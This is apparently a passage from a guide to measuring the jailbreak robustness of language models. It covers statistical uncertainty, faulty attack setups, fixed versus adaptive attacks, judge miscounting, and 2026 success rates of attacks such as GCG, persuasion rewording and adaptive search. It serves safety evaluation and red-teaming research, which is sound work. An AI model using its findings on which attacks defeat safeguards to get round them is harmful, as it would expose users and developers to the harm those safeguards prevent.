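With $\hat p=0.15$, $n=40$ and $z=1.96$, the interval runs from about 7% to 29%. With 60 successes in 400 requests, it runs from 12% to 19%. Even with no successes in 40, the true rate could be as high as 9%.

Published tests are often this small. Beyer and colleagues list evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. They add that the real uncertainty is probably larger than such intervals suggest, because a model's answers vary between runs and real users write different prompts.

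A small sample is enough to detect a large effect. A fall from 34 successes in 40 to 6 in 40 is very unlikely to be chance. For smaller differences, it helps to test both models on the same requests and look at those on which only one model failed. Suppose the first model fails on 12 requests and the second on 6. If the second model's 6 failures are all among the first's 12, there are 6 requests on which only the first model failed and none on which only the second did. A 6 to 0 split in either direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If the two sets of failures don't overlap, the split is 12 to 6, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 24% of the time.

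### Making sure the attack works

A low success rate may mean only that the attack is faulty. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable setups. The success rate varied from 71% to 85% depending on the chat template, the numerical precision and the rule for excluding unusable tokens. Without a system message, it was 47%. On Llama 2, mishandling one invisible whitespace token in the target answer, a mistake that produces no error message, lowered the success rate by 28%.

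The evaluator should first attack the model as it was before adversarial training and check that the attack's success rate is close to published figures. The evaluator should then attack the trained model, increasing the number of attack steps until the success rate stops rising.

### Why a fixed test set flatters a defence

A fixed test set usually contains attack prompts that worked on earlier models. Like any limited search, it gives only a lower limit on the damage an attacker can do, and the possible damage is likely to be much greater. Developers know the published attacks and often train on them or on similar ones, so the test partly measures how well the model has memorised known attacks. A real attacker sees the finished defence and can keep trying until something works.

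Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured this gap for 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They adapted their attacks to each defence and used a lot of computation. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Three of the 12 defences train the model on examples of attacks. Against one of these, Meta-SecAlign, attacks succeeded 2% of the time in a fixed test and 96% of the time when they were adaptive. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on weak or precomputed examples doesn't generalise. They say that only searching for perturbations inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack searched for. This agrees with the results on online generation, but their evidence comes from image models, and they didn't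 test R2D2, CAT or MixAT. They also picked the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, so their figures show that a determined attacker can break these defences but don't measure how often an ordinary one would.

Automated attacks don't find every weakness either. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded on every one.

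Two 2026 papers on prompt injection also found that adaptive attacks usually succeed more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive one. The average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and by 11.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B. The paper proposes its own defence, so its authors have some interest in showing that others are weak. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one in a few cases, mainly against defences that were already weak. An evaluator should therefore run both kinds of attack and count a request as broken if either succeeds.

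### When the judge miscounts

A judge can flag a harmless answer or miss a harmful one. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful answers, $t$ the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured success rate is then, on average,

$$t\alpha+f(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. Yet the measured rates of harmful answers are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless answers from the first model, but 90% and 30% from the second. False alarms matter most for a well-defended model. If the judge flagged answers at the second model's rates, a model that gave harmful answers 5% of the time would have a measured rate of 33%.

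Adversarial training can change these error rates by changing how a model writes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found in *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) that apologetic wording alone could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%. Combining several judges helped but didn't remove the bias. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues found in *Know Thy Judge* (2025) that changes such as a different writing style raised the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. A model trained to apologise could therefore look safer than it is if it apologises but still gives the harmful answer.

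The choice of judge matters as well. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, and 84% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three small chat models, prompted to act as judges, caught 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful answers. The comparison favoured the classifier, since the answers came from the set built to validate it. Gao also didn't tune the chat models' prompts, and larger models may do better.

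The HarmBench classifier also did badly on harder cases. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for *A Coin Flip for Safety* and found that four specialised judges did little better than chance. But people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the easy refusals, so the result doesn't mean that judges are near chance on all answers.

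Schwinn and colleagues also found that best-of-N looked like the strongest attack in one comparison but was the weakest after they corrected for false alarms. Best-of-N makes many tries, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 independent harmless answers.

Matching text against a list of refusal phrases can be even worse. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) initially used this method and measured an attack success rate of 40.8% (102 of 250 prompts) for Llama-3.1-8B. At least 49 of those successes were actually refusals that the program missed because they contained curly apostrophes instead of straight ones. A language model judge put the rate at 18.4%, or 0.4% if only clearly harmful answers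 counted. Niloy and Rahaman haven't validated that judge against human labels either.

Judges also have trouble distinguishing usable harmful answers from useless ones. For *Training with Honeypots* (2026), Simko, Pandey and colleagues generated answers that sound harmful but contain no workable instructions. Four common judges flagged 84% to 95% of them, almost as often as genuinely harmful answers. People rated these answers 1.5 out of 4 for usability and the genuinely harmful ones 3.4. A developer has to decide in advance whether a useless attempt to comply counts as a failure.

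Beyer and colleagues recommend checking a sample by hand, such as 100 answers, for every new defence. If the sample includes answers the judge didn't flag, the team can estimate $t$ and $f$ for the trained model and correct the measured rate $m$:

$$\alpha=\frac{m-f}{t-f}$$

Gao suggests a simpler correction, which multiplies the measured rate by the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't account for unflagged harmful answers.

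### What 2026 evaluations found about current models

The largest of these tests of current models is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. It covers 7,826 harmful requests and three Anthropic models. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judges, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. The table gives success rates as percentages.

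| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role play | 0.17 | 0.04 | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording (PAP) | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Adaptive search (TAP) | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |

The first row counts each of six disguises as a separate attempt, while the last counts each request once after several tries. But even if all 80 successful disguises against Opus 4.8 had worked on different requests, they would have succeeded on only 1.0% of requests, so adaptive search was still far more effective. Like the disguises, the persuasion attack doesn't adapt to the model's answers, yet it worked nearly as well as adaptive search on Fable 5.1. A model that resists well-known disguises may therefore still be vulnerable to other attacks that make only one attempt.

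Disguised requests worked much better on the seven older open models that Niloy and Rahaman tested. The disguised requests got at least partly harmful answers 62.3% of the time, though the judge rated only 7.1% of the answers clearly harmful.

Franco also varied how many judges had to agree. These rates (%) combine persuasion and adaptive search.

| Model | One judge enough | Three must agree | Four must agree | All five must agree |
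|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39 | 8.68 | 5.76 | 1.37 |
| Fable 5 | 4.45 | 3.53 | 2.72 | 0.82 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91 | 9.35 | 8.19 | 4.11 |

Fable 5 was the hardest to attack under every rule. Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when one judge was enough, but Fable 5.1 did three times worse than Opus 4.8 when all five had to agree.

Part of Fable 5's advantage came from not answering. It replied to 56% of the attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Counting only attempts that got a reply, adaptive search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, while the differences under persuasion remained. An empty reply does no harm, but the models weren't tested on harmless requests, so it's unclear how often ordinary users would get one too.

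The institute is independent of Anthropic, but it used its own attack software, so it has an interest in showing that the software works. Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacking model than the other two did, which may have raised its rates. Nobody has checked the judges' verdicts by hand on a large scale. The tests also left out the filters and monitoring that a finished product may have, so attacks on the product might succeed less often.

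Franco doesn't say how Anthropic trained these models, so we can't attribute the results to any of the three families. Google and OpenAI say they trained Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5-Mini on generated attack texts, but their published success rates for those models come from the companies' own tests.
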